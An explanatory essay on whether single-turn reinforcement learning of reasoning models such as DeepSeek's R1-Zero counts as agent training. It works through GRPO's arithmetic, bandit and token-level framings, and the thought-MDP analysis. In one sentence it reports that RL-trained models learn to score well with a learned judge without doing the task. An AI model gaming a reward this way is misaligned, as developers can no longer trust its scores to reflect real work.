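# Does single-turn reasoning reinforcement learning count as training an agent?

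## How reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning, and what is being asked

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both companies credited the models' results in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a system produces outputs, receives a score for them, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Engineers had long used the same method to train agents, such as programs that play Go, steer robots or, more recently, browse the web and repair software over dozens of steps. In the simplest case, a reasoning model in training only gets a maths problem, writes out its working and an answer, and receives a score. Whether this counts as training an agent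 depends partly on what happens during training and partly on what "agent" means.

### Imitation, reward and the chain of thought

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one, appends it, and runs the model again. RL researchers call the model a policy, their term for a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output in a given situation. The term comes from the study of games and control, and applying it to a language model does not imply that the model has aims.

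The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token in a large body of text (14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath R1). Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts paired with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. Both stages train the model to imitate, and a known weakness of imitation is that small errors can compound over a long sequence. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) illustrates this with an experiment from around 2009, in which the computer scientist Stephane Ross trained a neural network to copy his play in a kart-racing game. Ross kept to the middle of the track, so the network had few examples of how to recover near the edge, and its small errors grew until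 the kart fell off. A model can drift in a similar way during a long derivation, and the solutions people write down seldom show the writer noticing a mistake and going back.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards its final answer. Before o1, users mostly got one by prompting with a phrase such as "let's think step by step". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of that prompting trick. o1 was new in that RL shaped its chain of thought.

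A verifier, a program that checks the final answer and returns the reward, makes this practical. Lambert uses the question "What is the sum of all primes < 20?" as an example in *Lecture 5* of his course on training language models. The verifier extracts the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77. For a programming problem, it runs the submitted code against tests. The correctness check does not grade the model's reasoning in either case. An episode is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the reward. In single-turn reasoning RL, it consists of a problem, a chain of thought, an answer and a reward, and the model receives no outside input between the problem and the reward.

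### One training step of GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm first set out in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual choice until then, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going while the model is still writing it. GRPO does without that network and compares several answers to the same question with one another. A step runs as follows:

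1. The training program draws a group of answers to one question from the current model.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than its group: advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The program adjusts the model so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less so.

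Suppose a rather weak model produces eight answers to the question about primes and two of them are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. Each right answer lies 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. A right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, a wrong one −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. (Some software divides by seven rather than eight when it computes a standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54; nothing below turns on this.)

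If only one of the eight answers had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success affects the model's training more than a common one. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Lambert notes that developers therefore often keep only the problems that a model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, and that the training program for Olmo 3, an open model he helped to build, discards groups whose rewards are all the same and draws others to refill the batch.

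The update itself has a brake on it. For each token the program computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the model as it now stands divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. Writing A for the advantage, it then maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

averaged over the tokens of an answer and over the answers in the group. The clip function holds ρ inside a band of width ε on either side of 1. With A = +1.73, making a token more probable raises the objective until ρ reaches 1 + ε, after which there is nothing more to gain from that batch. With A = −0.58 the same happens on the way down. A further term subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek's later paper on R1 writes ρ for the whole answer instead of for each token, a difference of notation that matters once one starts counting decisions.

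This is a blunt way to assign credit. If a wrong answer lists the eight primes correctly but makes a mistake in the last addition, each of its tokens gets −0.58, including those in the correct list. But the list presumably also appears in the right answers, and the advantages in a group sum to zero (2 × 1.73 against 6 × 0.58), so a step common to all eight answers gets roughly no net push. The update favours whatever the right answers have and the wrong ones lack, though nothing in the training signal identifies that step. The arithmetic is the same as in supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers with positive and negative weights, which is why some people doubt that GRPO is far from supervised learning.

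### What DeepSeek and OpenAI disclosed

R1-Zero, the simpler of two models DeepSeek described, is the clearest public example of large-scale single-turn reasoning RL. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper, that they applied RL directly to the pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They used a fixed template that instructed the model to give its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and following the format. They avoided using a learned model to judge the reasoning because, in their experience, models trained with large-scale RL find ways to score well with such a judge without doing the task.

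Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 after that. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens during training, with more checking, more backtracking and, at one point, a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait", although no part of the reward was specifically for these changes.

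The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the training problems: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in the sciences, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily mark them. The figures don't fully match. At 32 questions a step, 10,400 steps come to about 333,000 questions, which DeepSeek reports as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies over 200,000 distinct problems, well above the roughly 88,000 listed. Still, the description was detailed enough for other groups to build similar training within weeks.

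R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at ordinary requests. So for R1, the model it offered to the public, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model and trained it in four stages, publishing scores after each. The table shows the scores on AIME and on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which another language model judges replies to open-ended requests.

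| Model | Stage just completed | AIME 2024 (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on reasoning problems only | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| R1, first checkpoint | Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| R1, second checkpoint | RL on reasoning problems, with a reward for staying in one language | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| R1, third checkpoint | Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 75.6 |
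| R1, final | RL on reasoning problems and general requests | 79.8 | 92.3 |

About 600,000 of the 800,000 supervised samples were correct solutions written by an earlier checkpoint; the rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and some software engineering. In the last stage, two learned reward models scored the general requests, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. These additions raised R1's AIME score by less than two points over R1-Zero's, but made its responses much better mannered. R1's behaviour is therefore not straightforward evidence of what reasoning RL does, because people's preferences and DeepSeek's taste in prose also shaped it. But the additions weren't agent training in any obvious sense either. The supervised samples average 1.0 rounds of conversation, and Guo and colleagues state that R1 cannot use tools such as search engines or calculators.

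Much less is known about o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that performance rose both with more RL and with more time spent thinking per question. OpenAI did not specify the algorithm, the training problems or the reward, or say whether the training included tools. On AIME 2024 it reported 74% for o1 with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o, its general-purpose model of the time. These figures compare two products, whereas DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero compare a model before and after RL. *o1 a technical primer*, which tries to reconstruct the method from such hints, acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how o1 works. People commonly class o1 with R1-Zero, which may well be right, but any argument that depends on the details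 of the training has to be based on R1-Zero.

### Agentic reinforcement learning

Agentic RL is RL in which the model acts over several turns and receives results from tools, programs or people between its actions. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes such an episode. The model starts with a goal stated in words and a first observation, which may be text or an image. It writes a chain of thought and then an action, such as a tool call or a piece of code. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats. Training aims to maximize the total reward over the episode. The chain of thought is now only one part of each turn, and what the model reads in later turns depends on its earlier actions.

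*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, distinguishes conventional from agentic RL using the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is the standard model of sequential choice, and consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and rewards. The survey describes conventional RL on language models as a "degenerate" MDP with a single step. The prompt is the only state, the whole response is the only action, and the episode then ends. Agentic RL has more than one step, the model sees only part of the state, and it can write text or take actions that fetch information or alter the environment. The survey classifies DeepSeek-R1's verifier as single-step.

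So one much-used classification already answers no. I wouldn't lean on it too heavily.

Preference training is the central example of the single-step category, and a 30,000-token derivation fits that category only because the formalism counts the whole response as one action. Zhang and colleagues also define agentic RL in words, as giving models capabilities such as planning, reasoning, tool use, memory and self-reflection. DeepSeek reports both reasoning and self-reflection in R1-Zero, so its training looks partly agentic under that definition, although the structure of its episodes does not fit. Episode structure is the better test for a training process because anyone can determine it from the set-up before seeing the results.

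The choice of algorithm doesn't help distinguish single-turn reasoning training from agent training. *AgentMath* (2025) trains a maths model that calls tools while it works, using GRPO with the same within-group normalisation as in single-turn training. The formulas barely change when tool results enter the episode.

### The process and the product

"Does this count as training an agent?" combines two questions that can have different answers: whether the training process is agentic, and whether the trained model is an agent. In April 2023, developers released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs that repeatedly prompted GPT-4, first to write a to-do list and then to work on each item. GPT-4 had learned mainly by imitation, according to Understanding AI, but these programs put it in the role of an agent by supplying a goal and a next step. It was a poor agent that lost track of its lists, and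 most users had given up by the end of the year. It did badly because it lacked competence, and a more capable model in the same loop could have done better without any agentic RL.

The reverse mismatch is also possible. Suppose a company trains a model over thousands of episodes with a search engine and a code interpreter, then uses it only to mark school essays, one reply per essay. The training was agentic, but in use the model does nothing one would ordinarily expect of an agent. It may still have habits from its training.

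We therefore can't infer the nature of the model from the word "single-turn". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) contrasts agents with single-turn language models, which it says neither keep persistent goals nor act directly on external systems. A model without tools can't act on external systems, but whether training has given it anything like a persistent goal is an empirical question that the number of turns doesn't settle. "Agent" is also ambiguous between two properties that a model could have to very different degrees: skill at long tasks with tools, and goal-directedness, which is the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its selecting outputs that bring about a particular outcome.

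Whether single-turn reasoning RL counts as agent training matters to anyone who hopes for highly capable AI without agents. They can point to R1-Zero, whose AIME score rose fivefold through training on isolated problems, but if that training was agent training, they can't use it as an example. Even if it wasn't, the example is limited. DeepSeek itself writes that pretraining had already equipped the model to produce plausible solutions for RL to pick out, and Lambert lists as an open question whether RL discovers new abilities or draws out old ones. Developers have also since moved on to training that mixes reasoning with tools.

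The classification would also matter for rules. A regulator or a company's safety policy might require extra testing for any model that had been through agent training. If the rule defined agent training as RL on a language model, it would cover R1-Zero and a great many ordinary chatbots. If the definition required tools or several turns, the rule would exclude R1-Zero and any later model trained the same way, however capable. A rule based on the finished model instead of its training would need tests for the skill or goals its drafters had in mind.

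## Is a chain of thought many decisions or one?

Peg solitaire on a small triangular board has fifteen holes and fourteen pegs. A peg can jump over a neighbour into an empty hole, and the player then removes the peg it jumped. The aim is to finish with a single peg, which takes thirteen jumps. Suppose a language model is given the starting position and writes a few thousand tokens of working, then a list of thirteen jumps. A verifier replays the list and returns a reward of 1 if every jump is legal and one peg is left. Training the model on this reward is single-turn reasoning RL, much like R1-Zero's training on maths problems.

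RL researchers have two standard ways to describe such an episode, either as several thousand decisions or as one. Most people would probably say that the model made thirteen. The count seems to matter because an agent, by most definitions, makes a series of choices. Zhang and colleagues used a formalism with one decision per episode when they put R1's verifier on the non-agentic side of their survey.

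### Two descriptions of the same episode

One way to describe a chain of thought is as a token-level Markov decision process (MDP). The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text plus that token. The reward is zero until the response finishes. *From r to Q* (2024) sets out this MDP before relating it to preference training. The state has to include the whole text because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that joining each token to the previous text makes the problem an MDP.

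The other description is a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler pulls one of several arms and gets a payout. Here the prompt is the context, each possible response is an arm, and the model pulls one arm per episode. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible responses of just ten tokens. No training program could try them all, so the model builds its response token by token, even though the whole response is treated as one choice in this description.

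*REBEL* (2024), which introduces a training algorithm in bandit notation, links this description to deterministic transitions, meaning that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The model writes the whole peg answer without any outside input along the way, so treating the answer as a single action loses no information about the episode.

### Why the training update comes out the same

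To improve the model, the training program estimates a policy gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that raises the average reward fastest. Describing a chain of thought as many decisions leads to a different formula than describing it as one, but both formulas give the same gradient when there is a single reward at the end.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, y_t for its t-th token and y_<t for the tokens before that one. Then

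log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t).

If the tokens in a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. The logarithms of the token probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36.

In the bandit description, a sampled response with reward R contributes R ∇ log π(y | x) to the gradient, where ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that increases what follows it. In the token-level MDP, each token contributes its own ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t), multiplied by all the reward that arrives from that token onwards. If the only reward comes at the end and the program doesn't discount later rewards, that amount is R for every token. So

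Σ_t R ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) = R ∇ Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t) = R ∇ log π(y | x).

This holds for each individual response, not just on average. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as the core formula behind GRPO and two related algorithms.

They also prove that crediting every token with the reward for the whole response gives the right gradient on average, even if that reward is the sum of rewards for individual tokens that nobody can measure. A token can't affect rewards that came before it, so including those rewards adds noise that averages out to zero. In the peg puzzle, a verifier that gave a thirteenth of a point at each legal jump would push the model in the same average direction as one that added up the points and gave the total at the end.

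The two descriptions do lead to different software. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second network to give each token its own advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates this practice with the token-level view, and GRPO's single advantage per answer with the bandit view, but it notes that many GRPO programs also apply a drift penalty to each token. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) favors the token-level MDP, mainly because it allows rewards on individual tokens. Informative token rewards should reduce the noise and let the model learn from fewer samples.

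Clipping also depends on whether each token or the whole answer counts as one decision, because the ratio ρ for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, none of the token ratios would be clipped, but the ratio for the whole answer would have passed the limit long before it reached 2.7. Engineers care about this because it affects how stable training is, but it is hard to see how it could affect whether the model is an agent.

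### How agent researchers count

People who build training systems for agents disagree about what counts as one decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and a simulated online shop in *RAGEN*. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describe general software for training agents. All three papers, like the survey, contrast agent training with single-turn RL.

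| Work | One action in single-turn RL | One action in agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The whole response | Some text, a tool call or a move in the environment |
| Wang and colleagues | The whole response | The model's output in one turn |
| Cheng and colleagues | One token | The model's output in one round of interaction |
| Luo and colleagues | One token | The whole output of one call to the model |

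The peg answer contains one action by the accounting in the first two rows and several thousand by the accounting in the last two, which gives five actions to an agent that calls a search engine four times before replying. R1-Zero's episodes can therefore contain far more decisions than an agent's, or fewer, depending on the unit used. Cheng and colleagues have practical reasons for their unit. If a program saves an agent's history as text and later turns it back into tokens, the result may not match the tokens the model produced. The history may also need shortening between rounds.

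*When Greedy Wins* (2025) counts both turns and tokens as steps, at two different levels. A language model repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms and sees the reward from each choice. Each turn is a step at the upper level, and each token is a step at the lower level. Under this scheme, the peg answer has one upper-level step and thousands of lower-level steps, which seems the most accurate of these descriptions.

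The four works in the table all describe agent training as having several turns, but researchers apply this convention loosely. Wang and colleagues train what they call agents on four environments, one of which is a single-turn choice between two gambles. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, complain that some researchers use "multi-turn" for a single question answered with tools.

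The survey's formal contrast goes beyond the number of steps. In its one-step column, a response always ends the episode and receives a single reward, with no discounting. In its agentic column, the next state can be uncertain, individual steps can earn rewards, and later rewards count for less. Most of these differences are typical of agentic tasks but not essential to them. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that Wang and colleagues use as a multi-turn task, is fully deterministic, and their PPO runs use no discount. The survey also allows for agents whose only reward comes on completing the task. The remaining differences are that agentic tasks have several steps and that observations arrive between them.

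Zhang and colleagues label the one-step column as preference-based fine-tuning, which trains a chatbot to give replies people prefer, and describe its reward as a score from a human or AI preference model. Yet they cite R1's rule-based verifier as a way of computing that reward, and a verifier that replays thirteen jumps doesn't measure preferences. The survey's history of the field also presents o1 and R1 as a stage between preference training and models that combine reasoning with tools, but its table has no column for that stage.

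The other complication is that the survey also discusses o1 and R1 under agentic capabilities, as examples of slow, deliberate reasoning. Its table of "mathematical reasoning agents" includes 1-shot RLVR, a method that applies RL with a verifier to as little as one maths problem. But near the start, the survey excludes RL that only improves a model's performance on static benchmarks, which fairly describes much of R1-Zero's training. So the survey is good evidence that researchers use turns to define agentic RL, but much weaker evidence about how to classify reasoning models.

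### The argument that it is RL in name only

Some researchers go further and doubt that single-turn reasoning training is RL in any interesting sense. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only*, trace the problem to two structural assumptions in the token-level MDP:

- The state is nothing but the prompt and the model's own previous actions.
- The reward comes only at the end, and the algorithm spreads it evenly over all the tokens.

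With these in place, they argue, the MDP collapses into a contextual bandit. Writing tokens builds an arm, and the model never navigates an environment whose state changes in response to it. They then simplify GRPO's formula. They drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model, since others had found that it makes little difference, and assume that ρ stays inside the clipping band. Every token of an answer has the same advantage, so the advantage moves outside the sum over tokens. Finally they separate the right answers from the wrong ones. What remains is

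A⁺ × (gradient of the log-probability of the right answers) + A⁻ × (the same for the wrong answers),

with A⁺ positive, A⁻ negative, and the correction ρ still attached to each token. The left half is supervised fine-tuning, and the right half is the same operation in reverse. Samineni and colleagues call the procedure filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning: sample answers from the current model, sort them with a verifier, fine-tune on them, and repeat.

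GRPO's weights depend on how often the model succeeds. At a success rate of p, they are √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one, before any division by the answer's length. When a quarter of the answers are right, the weights are +1.73 and −0.58, as in the earlier example about primes. The supervised version uses +0.5 and −0.5 at every success rate.

The experiments compare the two on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Training used about 7,500 problems from GSM8K and 8,000 from Countdown. The models wrote five answers to each problem, and each answer could be at most 1,024 tokens long. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

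| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Fine-tuning on right answers | Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 0.07 | 55.87 | 51.71 | 55.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.05 | 37.73 | 44.01 | 37.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 22.67 | 78.24 | 74.98 | 76.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.09 | 71.43 | 53.57 | 65.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8K | 35.78 | 62.01 | 57.31 | 63.07 |
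| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 75.13 | 84.59 | 81.95 | 83.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 0.01 | 55.96 | 56.92 | 54.91 |
| DeepSeek-math-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.07 | 82.4 | not reported | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 65.27 | 92.1 | not reported | 91.5 |

On GSM8K, GRPO and fine-tuning on both kinds of answer score within two points of each other for every model. PPO, which doesn't give every token the same credit, also scores close to them on the two largest models, at 81.9 and 91.8. The match is rougher elsewhere. On Countdown, the gap for Qwen-2.5-1.5B is five and a half points, more than the choice of a thousand test problems would easily explain. Samineni and colleagues also tested the Llama models trained on GSM8K on MATH-500, a harder set. The 3B model scored 40.8% before training, 34.0% after GRPO and 49.4% after supervised fine-tuning. They describe the supervised score as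 slightly higher than the GRPO score, but the difference is about 15 points.

Some of the starting scores are also odd. DeepSeek had already tuned DeepSeek-math-7B-Instruct for mathematics, so its score of 0.07% can hardly reflect its ability at school arithmetic. More likely, it wasn't putting its answers in the form the verifier expected. If so, much of the improvement comes from learning a format, which almost any of these methods would probably teach about equally well. The experiments are also much smaller than R1-Zero's training, where the model could write sixty times as much per answer.

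### What the supervised version keeps

The version in these experiments samples new answers from the current model at every step instead of using a fixed set of examples, so the training data change as the model changes. RL researchers call this on-policy sampling. The procedure also keeps GRPO's clipping and its correction for small changes in the model since it wrote the answers, and it skips any question whose answers are all right or all wrong. Unlike imitation, it also makes wrong answers less likely directly.

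It is very close to REINFORCE, an RL algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by R − b, where R is the reward and b is a baseline that doesn't depend on the response. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is 0.5, the weights are +0.5 and −0.5, as in the last column of the table. Setting b to 0 gives fine-tuning on right answers alone. Apart from the clipping, the skipped questions and a division by answer length, the experiment therefore compares one policy-gradient algorithm with REINFORCE at two values of b.

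Samineni and colleagues also tried setting b = 1, so that the model learns only from its wrong answers. Qwen-2.5-1.5B still improved from 22.67% to 76.04% on GSM8K. It is difficult to call this supervised learning, because the training never reinforced a correct solution. On Countdown, both Qwen-2.5 models scored zero with the same method. They had almost never answered correctly before training, and making a few of the many wrong answers less likely gives little indication of which answers are right.

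Giving every token the same credit is less of a shortcut than the critique suggests. As the derivation above showed, the full final reward is the correct credit for each token when there is no other reward and no discount. The original GRPO also divides that credit by the length of the answer, which isn't standard. An advantage of −0.58 becomes −0.0029 per token over 200 tokens but −0.00029 over 2,000, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less. Samineni and colleagues argue that this, and not better reasoning, is why answers grow during training. In their Countdown runs with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, wrong answers became much longer while right ones barely changed. The division may also partly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew. But the effect doesn't follow from treating text as an MDP, since one variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division.

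Samineni and colleagues also make a more modest claim than their title, and that claim holds up. They say the method works by exploring with the current model and filtering by outcome, without working out which step deserved the credit. That is still RL as the field usually defines it. A bandit is a special case of an MDP, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the two as response-wise and token-wise perspectives on the same training.

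### The puzzle one move at a time

In another version of the peg puzzle, the model submits one jump, the program carries it out and shows the new board, and the model submits the next. The reward is the same as before and comes at the end. This would count as agent training according to all four works in the table of units.

Moving from single-turn to multi-turn training need not change how credit is assigned to tokens, since spreading it evenly is common in both. When Wang and colleagues train with GRPO, they compute one advantage for the entire multi-turn episode and apply it to every token in it. Luo and colleagues give each action in an episode the same value, equal to the final return, and report steady improvement on database queries, document search and maths with a calculator. Wang and Ammanabrolu note that other multi-turn systems use only a final reward, or spread a turn's advantage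 evenly over its tokens. In their own experiments, they put rewards at the ends of turns and find that more frequent rewards speed up learning, though how well this works depends on the algorithm.

This is a serious problem for using the reduction to show that reasoning training isn't agent training. The algebra relies on right-or-wrong rewards and an equal advantage for every token, but not on the assumption that the state consists only of the model's own actions. In a multi-turn episode, the text also includes the program's messages, which the training software leaves out of the update because the model didn't choose them. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so training on the thirteen-turn puzzle reduces to filtered fine-tuning on transcripts of agents. If this reduction made R1-Zero's training RL in name only, the same would be true of much agent training.

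The assumption about states is more promising, since it concerns what happens during the episode, but it doesn't separate the two peg puzzles very well either. The board after each jump follows from the starting position and the jumps so far, so the model could work out everything the program shows it. A model that never lost track of a peg could do equally well in both versions, though real models do lose track, and the displayed board would presumably help them. The two versions would differ more in a game with chance in it, because a list of moves written in advance could not take account of what happened along the way.

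There is also no natural gap between the agentic and single-turn versions. In Sokoban, Wang and colleagues let the model submit several moves in one turn before it sees the board again, with up to five turns and ten moves in an episode. They found that a medium number of moves per turn worked best. If the limit in the peg puzzle rises from one jump per turn to thirteen, the agentic task becomes the single-turn one. A definition based on turns has to put its boundary at the highest limit, where the model no longer sees the updated board before it finishes.

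The two versions do differ in whether the model can take back a jump. In the single answer, it can try a sequence of jumps in its chain of thought, end up with two stranded pegs, and start again from the full board before it submits anything. When it submits jumps to the program one at a time, each jump permanently removes a peg.

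## Does thinking count as acting?

When a model solving a peg solitaire puzzle tries out a jump in its chain of thought, all fourteen pegs stay on the board. The jump is a thought action, a step that changes only the model's own working text. The model takes an environment action when it submits its thirteen jumps for a reward. Single-turn reasoning RL therefore trains thousands of thought actions for each environment action. R1-Zero had plenty of practice at acting if thought actions are actions in the full sense, but otherwise its only practice was submitting one answer per attempt.

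### Thought states and thought actions

It is a little puzzling that RL produces long reasoning, because reasoning receives no reward by itself. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) try to work out when RL will produce it. A model-free method, such as GRPO, learns which actions lead to reward without building a separate model of how its surroundings respond. Their main tool is the thought MDP, an ordinary MDP with some extra parts.

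The ordinary states now describe only the environment, and a discount factor γ multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes two steps late is worth 0.81. Hanna and Corrado add thought states, thought actions, and a rule for how thought actions change thought states. At each step, the policy picks either an environment action or a thought action based on both the environment state and the thought state. An environment action can earn a reward and change the environment, but it doesn't change the thought state. A thought action changes only the thought state and always earns zero reward. Thinking can therefore raise the reward only by changing which environment action comes later.

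They also assume that no reward is negative, since otherwise a policy might think forever to put off a penalty. Another assumption is that the environment waits while the policy thinks, which is reasonable for text or a board game but not for driving a car.

When a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, the environment state is the question plus whatever the model has put in its final response, and the thought state is its working so far. Writing "77" in the working is a thought action, but writing it again after the marker that opens the answer is an environment action, because the verifier checks only the answer. The same token can therefore be either kind of action, depending on whether the verifier checks it. If the submitted answer counts as one action, an episode of R1-Zero's training might contain ten thousand thought actions followed by a single environment action.

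The fit isn't perfect, because R1-Zero's format reward depended directly on the markers around its reasoning, and a chain of thought that reached the length limit left no room for an answer.

### Why an optimal policy never thinks

Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy in a thought MDP never takes a thought action. Suppose that one did, and that in some environment state it took k thought actions before it acted. Those thoughts earned nothing and changed nothing outside, so the value at the start is γ^k times the value at the thought state where the policy finally acts. A policy that took the same environment action straight away would get the full value, so the first policy wasn't optimal after all. (A policy that thinks forever gets nothing, which is worse still.)

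By this standard, the best response to the question about primes is to write "77" at once, and the best response to the peg puzzle is thirteen correct jumps with no working. Such a policy exists in theory because a policy can be any table that pairs situations with actions, including one that lists the answer to every problem. A language model has limited weights and limited computation per token, so it may be unable to represent that table. Hanna and Corrado leave limits of this kind to future work. In their result, thinking makes up for a policy that isn't good enough yet, and real models presumably always need some thinking for that reason.

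The proof also needs the discount factor γ to be below 1. DeepSeek used GRPO without discounting, which is equivalent to setting γ = 1. Delay then doesn't reduce the reward, so deleting the thoughts no longer improves the policy. A policy that reasons for 10,000 tokens and then answers correctly earns the same return as one that answers correctly at once. Some optimal policy still never thinks, but others can think for any length of time before answering. Even a γ of 0.9999 would make a large difference at the length of real chains of thought, since a delay of 10,000 tokens would shrink a reward of 1 to 0.37.

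### When training selects a thought

If the best policy never thinks, thinking has to come from somewhere on the way there. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, a procedure with two alternating steps. The first works out how much reward the current policy can expect from each state, and the second switches each state to whichever action looks best given those values. Write v(s, τ) for the value of environment state s together with thought state τ. The second step compares

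- for an environment action a: the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next environment state, with τ unchanged;
- for a thought action that leads to τ′: γ v(s, τ′).

It selects the thought only if the second quantity exceeds the first for every available a. One of those actions is the policy's old action, whose value was v(s, τ), so v(s, τ) < γ v(s, τ′). The policy must therefore already do better from the new thought state than from the old one. If it succeeds half the time from τ and γ is 0.9, it has to succeed more than 55.6% of the time from τ′. Without discounting, any success rate above 50% meets this condition, so the theorem still holds when γ is 1. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because some environment action the policy hasn't been using might be better than both the old action and the thought.

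Their example is a corridor of ten environment states with the goal at the right-hand end, γ = 0.9, and two thought states. Initially, the policy always walks left, away from the goal, in the first thought state and always walks right in the second. Five moves from the goal in the first thought state, walking left is worth nothing, switching thought state and then walking right is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and walking right immediately is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. After one round of policy iteration, the policy has learned to switch thought state first. After four rounds, it walks straight to the goal from nearby positions but still thinks first when it is far away. After ten, it walks right from everywhere and no longer thinks.

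R1-Zero's answers, by contrast, grew longer during training. This is less surprising when delay isn't penalized and the network can't store all the answers. GRPO's division by answer length may also have contributed.

The corridor policy could use the thought only because it started out with good behavior in the second thought state. Hanna and Corrado suggest that pretraining gives language models useful behavior of this kind. To test this, they gave eleven open models sums of five four-digit numbers, with 1,000 prompts in each of two conditions. In one condition, the prompt stopped at the equals sign, while in the other they added the working themselves, replacing the first two numbers with their total, then the first three, and so on. For 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, the model then only had to add 20018 and 6850.

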